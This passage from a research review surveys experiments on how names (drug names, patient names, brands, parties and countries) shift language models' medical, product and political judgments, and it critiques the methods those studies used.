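The last column doesn't always indicate ignorance. Meditron3 answered yes for almost every drug in the treatment task, real or not, so replacing the name could hardly change its answer. All three models are small because the method needs probabilities that many commercial models don't provide.

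The ending of a drug's name works well for identifying its class. Olmo 3 gave the right definition its highest probability 87% of the time for drugs it identified mainly by their endings, and 88% for those it knew by their full names. The difference was larger in the treatment task, where the model correctly accepted 59% of the first group and 70% of the second in its written answers. It also mixed up related drugs, describing antazoline as working like naphazoline and crediting seliciclib with trials of other cancer drugs ending in "-ciclib".

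The models' explanations often left out the shortcut. Mo and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices for 70 real drugs where the choice depended on the name's ending. Qwen2.5 picked the right definition 51 times and mentioned the ending in three of those explanations. Olmo 3 mentioned the ending more often with invented names, in 12 of 26 cases.

*When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), from Ai2, the research institute that built Olmo 3, reports that the model relied more on name endings for drugs that were rarer in its training data. The relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.21) and appeared only when the model chose definitions. In the treatment task, the model instead relied more on the beginning of the name for rarer drugs.

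An evaluator who replaces "semaglutide" with an invented name like "Tavrembi" hides the drug but also removes the ending "-glutide", from which an informed reader can tell that the drug imitates the hormone GLP-1. A name such as "doraglutide" keeps the class and hides the specific drug. Testing both invented names would show how much of a name effect comes from the ending and how much from what the model learned in training about semaglutide itself.

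### Chinese medicines with misleading names

The names of traditional Chinese medicines are a less reliable guide. Compound Danshen Tablets contain the herb danshen, but New Snow Tablets contain no snow. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, asked eight models to list the ingredients of 220 medicines from China's official pharmacopoeia. Most answers were wrong. The models often took a medicine's name literally, or started from an herb mentioned in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo tended to list only that herb, while others added common herbs.

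In a second test, the models judged whether a list of ingredients belonged to a medicine. Half the lists were correct, and the researchers had replaced half the ingredients in the others. Giving one 8-billion-parameter model the ten most relevant pharmacopoeia entries raised its accuracy from roughly 50%, about what it would get by guessing, to 82%.

Li and colleagues conclude that models rely primarily on names, but they never changed or removed a name, so their study cannot measure the effect of names. Some of the errors have nothing to do with names. One model specialized in Chinese medicine listed licorice for 153 of the 220 medicines, although only 55 contain it, which looks like a guess based on which herbs are common. A direct test would rename New Snow Tablets and check whether the models still gave the same ingredients. The models were also small or old, and in the successful version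 the name helped the system find the right entry.

### Medical terms are not patient cases

Ravideshik and Kejriwal tested models that match database records and found that removing names had the largest effect on a dataset they call BIO. Each of its 15,000 items pairs a term from MeSH, which librarians use to index medical articles, with the same concept in SNOMED CT, which hospitals use in health records. The dataset contains no patients, symptoms or treatment decisions.

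The comparison datasets pair records from general databases such as DBpedia and Wikidata, which cover films, people and places. Ravideshik and Kejriwal replaced the names in 500 correct pairs from each dataset and counted how many pairs' scores fell by more than two points on a ten-point scale. They used a short prompt and a stricter one with an instruction to rely only on the stated evidence.

| Model and prompt | DBpedia and Wikidata | DBpedia and YAGO | Medical terms |
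|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, short | 2.4% | 6.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, strict | 11.8% | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o, short | 2.8% | 1.0% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o, strict | 2.6% | 2.6% | 34.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short | 2.6% | 0.0% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict | 3.4% | 0.6% | 68.8% |

Removing half of the other evidence had far less effect, with large drops in at most 7% of the medical pairs, so the answers depended mostly on the names. Ravideshik and Kejriwal suggest that models have rarely seen these terms in training and so have little else to rely on without the names.

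A simpler explanation is that MeSH and SNOMED CT have no shared vocabulary for describing relationships, whereas two databases that describe a film will often both list its director. Without the names, a careful human might also doubt that a MeSH record and a SNOMED CT record match. The experiment included only correct pairs, so it can't show whether the models became worse at telling matches from non-matches or just less confident about everything. The experiment provides a lot of evidence about matching database records, but very little about whether a model would diagnose or treat someone differently.

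### Patient names and demographic details

A patient's name is normally irrelevant to treatment, but a model may infer sex or ethnicity from it, as in hiring. Even names that suggest the same group can affect a model differently. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compared 200 pairs of names matched on race, gender, frequency and length. In each pair, one name was a single token in three small models, such as Emily, and the other was a name that the models split into two or three tokens, such as Emilee.

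Partway through each model, the researchers then measured how much probability it gave to adjectives expressing medical concern, such as "worried" and "ill", compared with words such as "healthy". Within the same group, the scores differed systematically between single-token names and names split into several tokens. They also found that changing the models' activations along the directions they had measured shifted later choices. They did not test diagnoses or treatments, so it is unclear whether a difference in this score would affect patient care.

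Auditing a medical model by changing patients' names may also change whether the name is a single token or several. In one count of fairly common names, 47.2% of those associated with White people were a single token in at least one of 12 tokenizers, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. Evaluators can match names on their number of tokens, or keep the name fixed and state the patient's race or sex directly.

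*BioPulse-QA* (2026) includes tests that change age or gender details in questions about drug labels. GPT-4o scored 0.86 out of 1 before and after the change in both tests. This is some evidence that such details don't affect the model's answers to factual questions. But some answers may have improved while others got worse, leaving the score the same, and a question about a drug label leaves less room for bias than a decision about whom to send for a scan.

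### When a different answer is correct

Changing a demographic detail can change the correct medical advice. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, can cause serious birth defects, so a model should suggest it less readily to a 25-year-old woman than to a man of the same age. Aspirin is a common painkiller for adults but can be dangerous for a child with a viral infection, so a model should not give the same advice for both.

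A patient's name may be the only clue to a relevant fact. If a note describes a 30-year-old with abdominal pain but doesn't give the patient's sex, it is sensible to recommend a pregnancy test for Maria but not for Mark. If every version of the note states the patient's sex, changing the answer with the name is much harder to justify. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of names should therefore state every clinically relevant detail and change only the name.

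When the detail itself is the subject of the test, the evaluator needs to know how much the answer ought to change:

excess difference = difference in the model's answers − difference that clinicians consider justified

In a hypothetical example, clinicians agree that a test is appropriate for 80% of the women and 30% of the men in a set of otherwise identical cases. The model recommends it for 85% of the women and 20% of the men. The model's gap is 65 points and the justified gap is 50, so the excess is 15 points. A model that recommended the test for 55% of both groups would show no gap, but it would miss many women who need the test and recommend it for many men who don't.

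Clinicians should agree on the expected answers before they see the model's, and should date them because recommendations can change. American laboratories long used a formula that gave Black patients higher estimates of kidney function than other patients with the same blood test result. In 2021 an expert task force recommended a formula without race. A model that still adjusts for race may accurately repeat older medical texts, but its answer is wrong under the newer recommendation.

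## Do models recommend the better product or the familiar brand?

Unlike Advil and ibuprofen, two moisturizers with the same listed ingredients may differ in ways the list leaves out, and the brand may be a clue to those differences. Researchers have therefore tested how often models choose a familiar brand when the stated facts are equal, and how much better an unfamiliar product has to be before models choose it.

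### Ten identical skincare products

Chu and Hou ran the battery and cable tests as a smaller check on their main experiments, which used skincare because buyers can't easily judge its quality in advance. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten products. In each list, one product came from a real brand (CeraVe, Paula's Choice or EltaMD) and nine had invented names such as "SkinSync Innovations". All ten had the same price, active ingredients, 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. The model had to recommend one to a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin.

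The real brand won all 670 trials, in both English and Chinese. Without any preference, it would have won about 67.

The preference is consistent but may be weak, because even a slight preference for one name can decide the choice every time when nothing else separates ten products. The listings also differed slightly, since each product had its own short, neutral description.

### A better product under an invented name

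Chu and Hou then presented products in pairs, one from a real brand and one with an invented name, and gave each either good or bad specifications.

| Specifications | Real brand chosen |
|---|---|
| Both good | 96.6% |
| Both bad | 96.7% |
| Real brand better | 95.8% |
| Invented brand better | 3.0% |

When the invented brand was clearly better, the real one won only 1.7% to 4.6% of the time, depending on the type of product. The better specifications won 95.8% of the time under the real name and 97.0% under the invented one, so the name-swap formula used earlier for the headphones would give a name effect of about zero. But when the specifications were equal, the real brand won almost every time. A large gap in quality hides the effect of the name, so an evaluator who tested only large gaps would wrongly conclude that the models ignored brands.

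Chu and Hou gave the invented brand advantages of different sizes to find how large an advantage it needed to win half the time. In the rating test, it won 6.0% of the time with no advantage and 64.3% with 0.1 extra stars. A straight line between these two results crosses 50% at about 0.075 stars. By the same method, a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews would give even odds. They tested nothing between zero and 0.1 stars, so the exact crossing point is an estimate that assumes the win rate rises in a straight line.

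The models also differed widely, which the pooled threshold doesn't show. When the invented brand had 0.1 extra stars, GPT-4o-mini chose it 92% of the time and Gemini 83%, but Claude only 22%. Even with larger rating advantages, Claude never reached even odds, choosing the invented brand at most 42.5% of the time.

Claude still took quality into account. In the earlier test, the three models together chose the worse product from a real brand only 21 times. Even if Claude made all 21 of those choices, it still picked the better product about nine times in ten. A higher rating alone does not seem to be enough for Claude to pass over a familiar brand.

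A false claim can make models recommend a product as often as a higher rating would. When the invented brand's description mentioned a fabricated clinical trial with 120 participants, it won 73% of the time, about as often as with 0.17 extra stars. In lists of ten, the real brand won 20% of the time when one invented brand made such a claim and 94% when all nine did. The models went back to choosing the familiar brand once the claim no longer set any one product apart. Models that judge products by their stated facts instead of their names therefore help buyers only if those facts are true.

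### Does the brand explain only 1.2% of the ranking?

In another experiment, Chu and Hou varied brand, quality and position in the list over 14,395 trials. Quality explained 82.4% of the variance in a product's rank, position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. Brand seems to matter more when the results are compared by average rank, where 1 is the top of ten.

| Quality | Real brand | Invented brand |
|---|---|---|
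| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

The real name raised a medium-quality product by more than four positions in the list. It made almost no difference for high- and low-quality products, because they were already at the top or bottom.

The 1.2% depends on how widely the experimenters varied quality:

brand's share = variance due to brand / total variance

In an example with invented numbers, half the products carry a real brand, which raises them two positions in the ranking on average. This adds 1 to the variance in rank. If quality adds 22 and chance adds 2, the brand's share of the variance is 1/25, or 4%. If the experimenter makes the differences in quality one-fifth as large, quality adds only 22/25, or 0.88. The brand's share then rises to 1/3.88, or 26%, although a real brand still raises a product by two positions on average.

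The 1.2% also depends on the mix of real and invented brands. The average ranks in the table give that figure if one product in ten carried the real brand and the three quality levels were equally common. With equal numbers of real and invented brands, the same ranks would give about 3%.

The percentage is therefore a poor measure of how often a name would decide a purchase. A shopper who has already filtered by price and rating is usually comparing similar products, which is closer to the medium-quality case. The effect is more useful when reported as positions gained, or as the number of extra stars that would offset it.

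Another option is to estimate the preference for a brand while holding price and quality fixed. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) did this by having 28 models choose between real New York hotels in 3,600 tasks. Five models nearly always chose the first option. Eleven of the other 23 preferred each of the five major chains to an independent hotel with the same price, star rating and reviews.

Location explained part of this. After Kireyev also controlled for neighborhood, the number of models that preferred all five chains fell from 11 to 7. GPT-5.4's preference for Wyndham was the largest, and its odds of choosing a Wyndham hotel over a comparable independent one fell from about 8.8:1 to about 3.4:1. Kireyev never changed a hotel's name, so any other differences between hotels that the controls missed would still count as a preference for the chain.

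### Real product pages with only the names changed

Monaco and colleagues had models rank product pages that differed in many ordinary details besides their names. The questions covered insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport in Italy. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and DeepSeek V3.2 answered them without searching the web. Replacing the names on one page with invented ones changed its average rank from 3.21 to 3.65.

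Five versions of the page help locate the source of this 0.44-position loss.

| Brand name | Product name | Positions lost compared with the true names |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0 |
| True | Invented | 0.14 |
| More popular real brand | Invented | 0.20 |
| Less popular real brand | Invented | 0.25 |
| Invented | Invented | 0.44 |

The brand name accounts for 0.30 of the 0.44 positions. About 0.08 of that may come from the mismatch between the text and another company's name, though this estimate was not statistically significant. It may also include some recognition of the original brand, which the models could identify in 38% of answers when the page had no names.

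The remaining loss, about 0.22 positions, is the difference between using an unrelated real brand and using an invented one. On these estimates, about half of the total effect comes from whether the name belongs to a real company, not from the page's own brand.

The page ranked higher under a real brand than under an invented one, but a more popular brand brought no clear additional benefit. It ranked only 0.05 positions higher under the more popular real brand than under the less popular one, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.22. In 15 questions, the researchers could also use each real brand's own product names. The page then ranked 0.27 positions higher under the more popular brand than under the invented one, and 0.29 higher under the less popular brand.

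The advantage of the true names ranged from 0.24 positions with DeepSeek to 0.57 with GPT. Across sectors, it ranged from 0.26 in sport to 0.68 in fashion and beauty, but these figures are rough because each sector had only six questions. The overall effect, measured on the original text, stayed between 0.39 and 0.49 when any one of the 24 questions was left out.

The loss of less than half a position in this experiment and the brand that won all 670 trials with the skincare lists are both compatible with models using brand names mainly to separate products that otherwise seem similar. The skincare lists removed every other reason to choose, while the pages in this experiment differed in price, features and terms. The two results also use different scales. A tiny preference can decide every trial between otherwise equal products without changing an average rank much.

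### Fame and recommendation

When people ask for a recommendation without listing any products, the model has to choose the brands itself. In a separate audit, Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers from three of the four models. The 20% of brands with the most Google searches appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred, whether or not the model could search the web.

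In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) found limited evidence that six models followed conventional brand popularity. The models' recommendations were more closely associated with search interest and online conversation. Monaco and colleagues measured popularity by search volume, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Neither association shows that public attention causes the recommendations, because good products also attract searches and discussion.

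The first brand a model names is usually not the one it would pick. Parikh, who found that models named Nike but recommended Brooks, asked them for recommendations and then asked which one they would pick. The brand a model gave when asked to name one was among its recommendations 83% of the time but was its final pick only 31% of the time. In three open models, the preference for the less obvious brand grew by 11 to 24 percentage points during preference optimization, a stage of training in which a model learns which of two answers is better. The training data for this stage contained almost no brand comparisons, so the preference seems to come from a broader idea of what makes a good answer.

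A known name can even make a model less likely to recommend a product. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, asked small models from OpenAI and Google to choose the top three of five products, first with the brand names hidden and then with them visible, keeping the descriptions the same. The OpenAI model put the internet provider Spectrum in the top three 33 percentage points less often when its name was visible, and Google Fiber 12 points more often. Many of the questions were about fiber internet and Spectrum is mainly a cable company, so the model may have used relevant knowledge rather than shown a general bias against the brand.

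In another version, Chen and Koudas rotated the names among the descriptions and told the models that the names were random and carried no information. With the OpenAI model, the same description still reached the top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. Knowledge of the companies cannot justify this difference, because the names were assigned to descriptions regardless of which company they belonged to.

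### "Global brand" and "local brand"

An earlier study shows that models can keep a similar preference when brand names are removed. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024), in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, had four models complete sentences about shoes, clothing, drinks and electronics. For example, a sentence might describe shoes from "Nike (a global brand)", and the model chose "fashionable", "unfashionable" or "alright" to complete it. In the reverse task, the model saw the adjective and chose the brand. The models tended to link global brands with positive words and local brands with negative ones.

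The models might have known little about companies such as Jmofs, a Nigerian shoe brand, so Kamruzzaman and colleagues repeated the test with only the phrases "global brand" and "local brand" in place of names. The association persisted and was stronger than with names in seven of the eight comparisons. For GPT-4o's choice of adjectives, it rose from 0.14 to 0.39 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

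The named sentences also contained the words "global" or "local", so the experiment never tested the names alone, but it does show that these labels were enough to produce the preference. An evaluator who replaces "Jmofs" with "a local shoe brand" removes the name but adds the word "local", which has its own associations.

Those associations depend on the question. When the user gave their country and said that a global and a local brand cost the same, GPT-4o recommended the local one 75% of the time, Llama 3 85% and Mistral 76%. Gemma still preferred the global brand, choosing the local one only 23% of the time. GPT-4o's recommendations also varied by product. It recommended local brands almost every time for shoes, clothing and drinks but global ones 98% of the time for electronics.

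### Is an invented name neutral?

A gap between a real and an invented brand could mean that the model favors the name it knows, distrusts the name it doesn't, or both. Chu and Hou argue against a general penalty on unknown names because the invented names needed only about 0.07 extra stars to match Duracell and 0.13 to match Anker. But the models could still penalize every unknown name by the same small amount and favor Anker more than Duracell.

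The brand lists from the skincare experiment make a penalty for invented names more plausible. Before the tests, Chu and Hou asked the models for their top five brands in each category. In Chinese, EltaMD appeared in at most 20% of the sunscreen lists, yet the models chose it over the invented brands in every trial. Either recognizing a name is enough to break a tie, or the models penalize invented names.

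The sound of the names could have contributed. GPT-4o-mini wrote the candidate names, and "DermalVibe Solutions" and "ExfoTech Systems", for example, sound more like software companies than skincare brands. A model might rank them lower for that reason, even if it would not rank a product lower for having an unfamiliar name that suited it.

Monaco and colleagues are more open to the possibility that generative search engines penalize unfamiliar brands. They use an invented name to stand in for a company founded after the model's training. They found that an invented brand ranked below even a less popular real one, which is equally consistent with a penalty for unfamiliar names and a bonus for recognized ones.

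Rankings cannot show whether a model favors familiar brands or penalizes unfamiliar ones, because one product can rise only if another falls. The difference hardly matters to a new company, which ranks lower either way, but it matters to an evaluator. If the model penalized unfamiliar names, every comparison between a real brand and an invented one would overstate the effect of the model's knowledge of the real brand.

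Hiding the names does not settle the question either. In the experiment by Chen and Koudas, Loopio, a business software company in a market about which the OpenAI model has little information, gained 16 points when its name became visible. So an obscure company can do better with its name visible than hidden, at least when its competitors' names are revealed too. But the number of places in the top three was fixed, so some of Loopio's gain may reflect its competitors' losses.

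An evaluator could instead have the model score each page alone under a familiar brand, an invented name and a placeholder. If the invented name scored well below the placeholder, that would suggest a penalty for the invented name, although the model may react to the placeholder as well. Monaco and colleagues propose testing real brands founded after the model's training. The model would be just as unfamiliar with these names, but people chose them to sell actual products. If these brands ranked as low as invented ones on the same page, unfamiliarity would be the likely cause. If they ranked higher, the cause would probably be something else about the invented names.

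## Do political judgments change when parties, countries and sources are hidden?

A political text often names its author as well as the party or country it is about, and either name may affect a model's judgment. Researchers have tested for both effects by presenting the same words or events under different names.

### The same statement from another author

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 50 short statements each on 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates, climate policy and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements on a scale from 0 to 1. It rated every statement ten times, once with no author given and nine times with a different author each time, such as "a person from France" or an unnamed language model, which produced 192,000 ratings in total. The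 study was published in *Science Advances* in November 2025, and the following results come from the earlier preprint.

With no author shown, every model's average agreement with every other model's statements was above 90%. The main exception was on Taiwan, where DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with Grok 2's statements was only 56%. Agreement was generally high partly because the models wrote the statements in answer to a question about the right position to hold, which tends to produce moderate views that other models will accept. When ratings are this high, adding an author label can lower them much more than it can raise them.

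Attributing a statement to "a person from China" produced the largest shifts. Across all topics, it lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.2 percentage points, the biggest drop among the four models, even though DeepSeek is Chinese. The drops were larger on international politics. Attributing a statement to an AI made very little difference.

| Rating model | Change with "a person from China", international politics | Change with an unnamed AI author, all topics |
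|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.43 points | −0.53 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.22 points | −0.34 points |
| Mistral Large | −4.51 points (not significant) | −0.85 points |
| o3-mini | −2.64 points | +0.60 points |

Individual ratings moved much further than the averages. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" to 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favor of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author became American, because the statement did not fit the American system. An average drop of 24 points could therefore mean that ratings for about a quarter of the statements fell from near-full agreement to zero while the rest hardly changed.

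Germani and Spitale conclude that the models judge a statement by the view they expect its author to hold, and are not hostile to Chinese people. DeepSeek seems to have rated whether the statement suited its author instead of whether it agreed with the statement. Some other results fit this explanation. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's agreement rose by 1.2 points with a Chinese author and fell by 1.5 points with an American one. On environmental topics, Chinese authors received no visible penalty.

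A more direct test would show models statements that match the Chinese government's position and attribute them to a Chinese author. Agreement should stay the same or rise if the explanation is right, and fall if models discount Chinese authors in general.

### A policy's foreign supporters

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, tested newer models on two policies, a shared digital customs platform and a shared platform for reporting cyberattacks. Each prompt named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter of the policy, and the model scored the policy from 0 to 100. Some prompts also required a short justification.

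| Model and prompt | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, score only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5, with justification | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet, score only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet, with justification | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, score only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with justification | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
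| DeepSeek, score only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, with justification | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

DeepSeek's scores hardly differed between the four supporters until it had to justify them. It then rated the Russian-backed policies 33 points lower than before. The same request reduced Gemini's penalties for China and Russia. Asking a model for reasons can therefore change its judgment.

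Chupilkin tested only these two policies, with ten runs for each combination of policy and supporter. Every version named a supporter, so the gap could reflect a bonus for Western support as well as a penalty for support from China and Russia.

### Party labels on the same sentence

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) was an early test of how party names affect models' judgments, using a task that political scientists often give to human coders. Four models classified 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. One statement was "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." The models classified each statement with no party named and under the names of four parties, from the Greens on the left to the Freedom Party (FPÖ) on the far right.

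Compared with no label, the Greens' name made a "positive" classification 13.9 percentage points more likely, and the center-left Social Democrats' name made one 6.7 points more likely. The FPÖ's name made a "negative" classification 17.2 points more likely. The center-right People's Party's name had a smaller negative effect, which was significant in only some of the statistical models.

In an earlier experiment with the same statements, human coders reacted only to the names of the Greens and the FPÖ. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that labels affect language models more than people. Using the same statistical method for both, they estimate that the Greens' name raised "positive" classifications by 22 points among human coders and 45.6 points among models. But a different method gave the 13.9 points above for the same model answers, so the comparison depends heavily on the method. The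 models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3, are also old.

Newer models did well on a different task, explaining a party's position to a voter. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash passages based on the official voting guides for the 2025 German and Dutch elections. Other models judged whether each explanation was faithful to the passage, impartial and suitably certain. With clear passages and real party names, explanations for each of the seven German parties scored between 94% and 99%.

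Peters and colleagues then replaced the party names with labels such as "Party A". When the passages were clear, most scores barely changed. The main exception was how much a model softened a party's rhetoric. GPT-5.4 had softened some German parties' language, and hiding the names partly corrected this. The correction was largest for the far-right AfD and smallest for the center-left SPD. The judges disagreed more about softening than about other aspects of impartiality, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The effect did not appear in the Dutch data when the names were hidden.

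When the passages were vague, hiding the names slightly improved faithfulness and certainty for most German parties. With GPT-5.4 and Qwen, however, the scores clearly fell for BSW, a left-wing party founded in 2024. Peters and colleagues suggest that models know too little about newer parties to notice when the evidence is inconclusive. That might explain why BSW scored low when it was named, but not why hiding the name lowered its scores further. BSW had usable passages for only 17 of the 38 policy questions, so the fall may also be due to the particular topics or to chance.

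The effect of party names was clearer when Peters and colleagues removed the relevant passage. GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen usually said that the evidence was missing, but sometimes answered from memory. When they did, Claude's answers matched the party's actual position 93% of the time and Qwen's 79%. As with the celebrity names earlier, a check for factual accuracy would miss most of these answers from memory. Such answers could mislead voters if a party changes its position after the model is trained.

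### Reversing the roles of two countries

Changing a country's name in a real news story usually changes the facts too. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Poli-Bias* by writing 61 hypothetical future scenarios in which one country violates international law and another is the target. For example, Russia might attack Ukraine in one version of a scenario and Ukraine might attack Russia in the other, while the year, the invented town names and every other detail stay the same.

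Seven open-weight models answered 5,600 such pairs of prompts. They classified the violation, rated its severity, or argued the case for one side. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two answers in each pair and scored how much they differed in wording, severity, argument, legal standards and blame, each from 0 to 3. A total of 0 means the model treated both countries alike, and the maximum is 15.

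Two long answers always differ somewhat, even when the choice of country has no effect. Abboud and colleagues therefore also tested controls, which were fictional countries and real pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than the controls. The extra unevenness ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B.

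Rewording the opening sentence without swapping the countries provided another baseline. Swapping countries in conflict or tension changed the answers by 1.24 points more than this rewording did. For the control pairs, the difference was 0.57 points. Differences in the depth of argument were almost as large after rewording as after swapping the countries, so they mostly reflect general inconsistency. Differences in wording and blame depended more on the countries.

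Some of the unevenness came from models rejecting a scenario's premise. Qwen3.5-122B did this for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of pairs involving conflict or tension, for example by calling the events factually wrong. Without the pairs containing refusals or rejected premises, its total fell from 4.96 to 3.27. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest total, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions, so a low score can mean that a model is equally unhelpful to both sides.

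The judge's response to the country names explains little of the result. When Abboud and colleagues hid the names from the judge, scores for the conflict and tension pairs fell only 0.20 points more than scores for fictional countries.

### Opposite questions and post-training

The Poli-Bias score measures how much two answers differ, but not which country they favor. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) measured which country models favor. They wrote 79 short scenarios, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft that entered its airspace, and used them with 28 pairs of countries. Each country appeared in both roles and in both positions in the prompt, so a preference for defenders or for the first option would cancel out.

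Bladon and Bent also asked which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. A model that favors China should choose China for the first question and the other country for the second. If it chooses China both times, it may be responding to the word "China" regardless of the question. They based their main results on the 31 scenarios in which the answers usually reversed as expected. A looser filter kept 75 scenarios and did not change the direction of the results.

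The seven models came from different developers. Each had a base version, trained only to predict text, and a chatbot version, made by training the base version further on example answers and feedback (post-training). Bladon and Bent measured preference in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and positive numbers favor China. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 before post-training and +2.91 after it, or odds of about 18 to 1 in favor of China.

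Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. The exception was 01.AI's Yi. Bladon and Bent conclude that these preferences come from post-training and that their direction mostly follows the developer's country. With only seven developers, the pattern could be due to chance (p = 0.125 in a simple test). Only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China.

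The evidence about where the preference comes from is also suggestive. A base model may have a preference that doesn't show up in multiple-choice questions, and post-training may only make it visible. The base models also weren't all neutral. Six of the seven scored between −0.73 and −0.15, where −0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1 against China. Bladon and Bent set aside the seventh, GLM 4, which scored −1.47, because it may already have had some post-training. Developers disclose too little to show which stage of post-training matters or whether they intended the effect.

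The preference also depended on how the model answered. When Qwen 2.5 had to give a brief explanation before choosing, its final choices were almost evenly split. Its underlying probabilities still favored China, but much less than before, at +0.84. An instruction to answer neutrally more than halved the preference on one question and reduced it by about a third on the other. The language of the prompt also affected some models' preferences. The French model Mistral scored −1.46 on preference for France when prompted in English and +0.45 when prompted in French, although with the English prompt it put little probability on either permitted answer.

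Invented country names did not remove the effect. Of eight such names, Qwen favored the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, while Mistral favored "Bretherland" most. Like invented names for people, these names still suggest an origin.

### Does GPT-4o value lives differently by nationality?

In early 2025, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues) appeared to show that GPT-4o values a person's life differently depending on their country. The researchers gave models two outcomes at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models had to answer "A" or "B". An outcome might be that a certain number of people from one country are saved from a terminal illness.

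This is a label experiment because country and number are the only information given about the people. If the countries were hidden, two groups of the same size would be identical, giving a consistent model no basis for preferring either.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model chooses more often. They treated each utility as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that

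probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts a standardized difference into a probability. They then fitted a curve showing how utility grows with the logarithm of the number of people saved, and calculated how many people from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. GPT-4o ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. The most striking exchange rates were about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about 20 for one Nigerian life.

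Such a large ratio can come from a fairly mild preference. If utility grows at the same rate for both countries, the exchange rate is

exchange rate = e^(g / a)

where g is the difference in utility between equal numbers of people from the two countries, and a is how fast utility grows with the logarithm of the number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that g is 0.7, a is 0.3 and every σ is 1. The model then prefers one nationality 69% of the time when the groups are the same size. It prefers the larger of two groups from the same country only 56% of the time when that group is twice as large. The exchange rate is e^(0.7/0.3), or about 10. In this example, the ratio is large mainly because the model pays little attention to how many people are saved.

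The wording of the question also matters. A critic pointed out that a model could interpret it as being about which news would be better to hear rather than which outcome the model would bring about. With the original wording, GPT-4o-mini seemed in some cases to put a surprisingly low dollar value on a life. After the critic reworded the question, the model chose saving lives over receiving $30 in more than 99.9% of cases. Preferences between nationalities and between religions also became much weaker in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

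In the discussion that followed, Mazeika said the options were meant to be compared with an assumed baseline, not treated as mutually exclusive. He also said letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. The large ratios therefore describe how models answer one particular question without reasoning first.

Adding a neutral option had an even stronger effect. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had GPT-4o compare the lives of people of different nationalities on rating scales with and without a neutral midpoint. The results resembled those of Mazeika and colleagues when there was no midpoint, but GPT-4o consistently valued the lives equally when there was one.

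A forced choice can exaggerate a weak preference, as in the skincare tests, and a neutral option can hide one. Forced choices are more informative about a system that has to pick one person over another, while neutral options are more informative about a system that can treat them equally or pass the decision to a human.

Another writer later reran the method and found a large difference between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens". Both labels describe essentially the same people, so the difference is hard to interpret as a stable view of what their lives are worth. The model may be responding to how positive or negative each phrase sounds.

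It is also unclear whether these preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted similar utilities, including for saving people from different countries, and tested whether models produced better work for the outcomes they preferred. It found no such effect in 8,400 blind comparisons, even though the paired outcomes differed substantially in utility. This is some evidence that the preferences don't affect the quality of a model's work, but they could still affect its decisions when it has to choose between people directly.

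### When a party or country name is relevant

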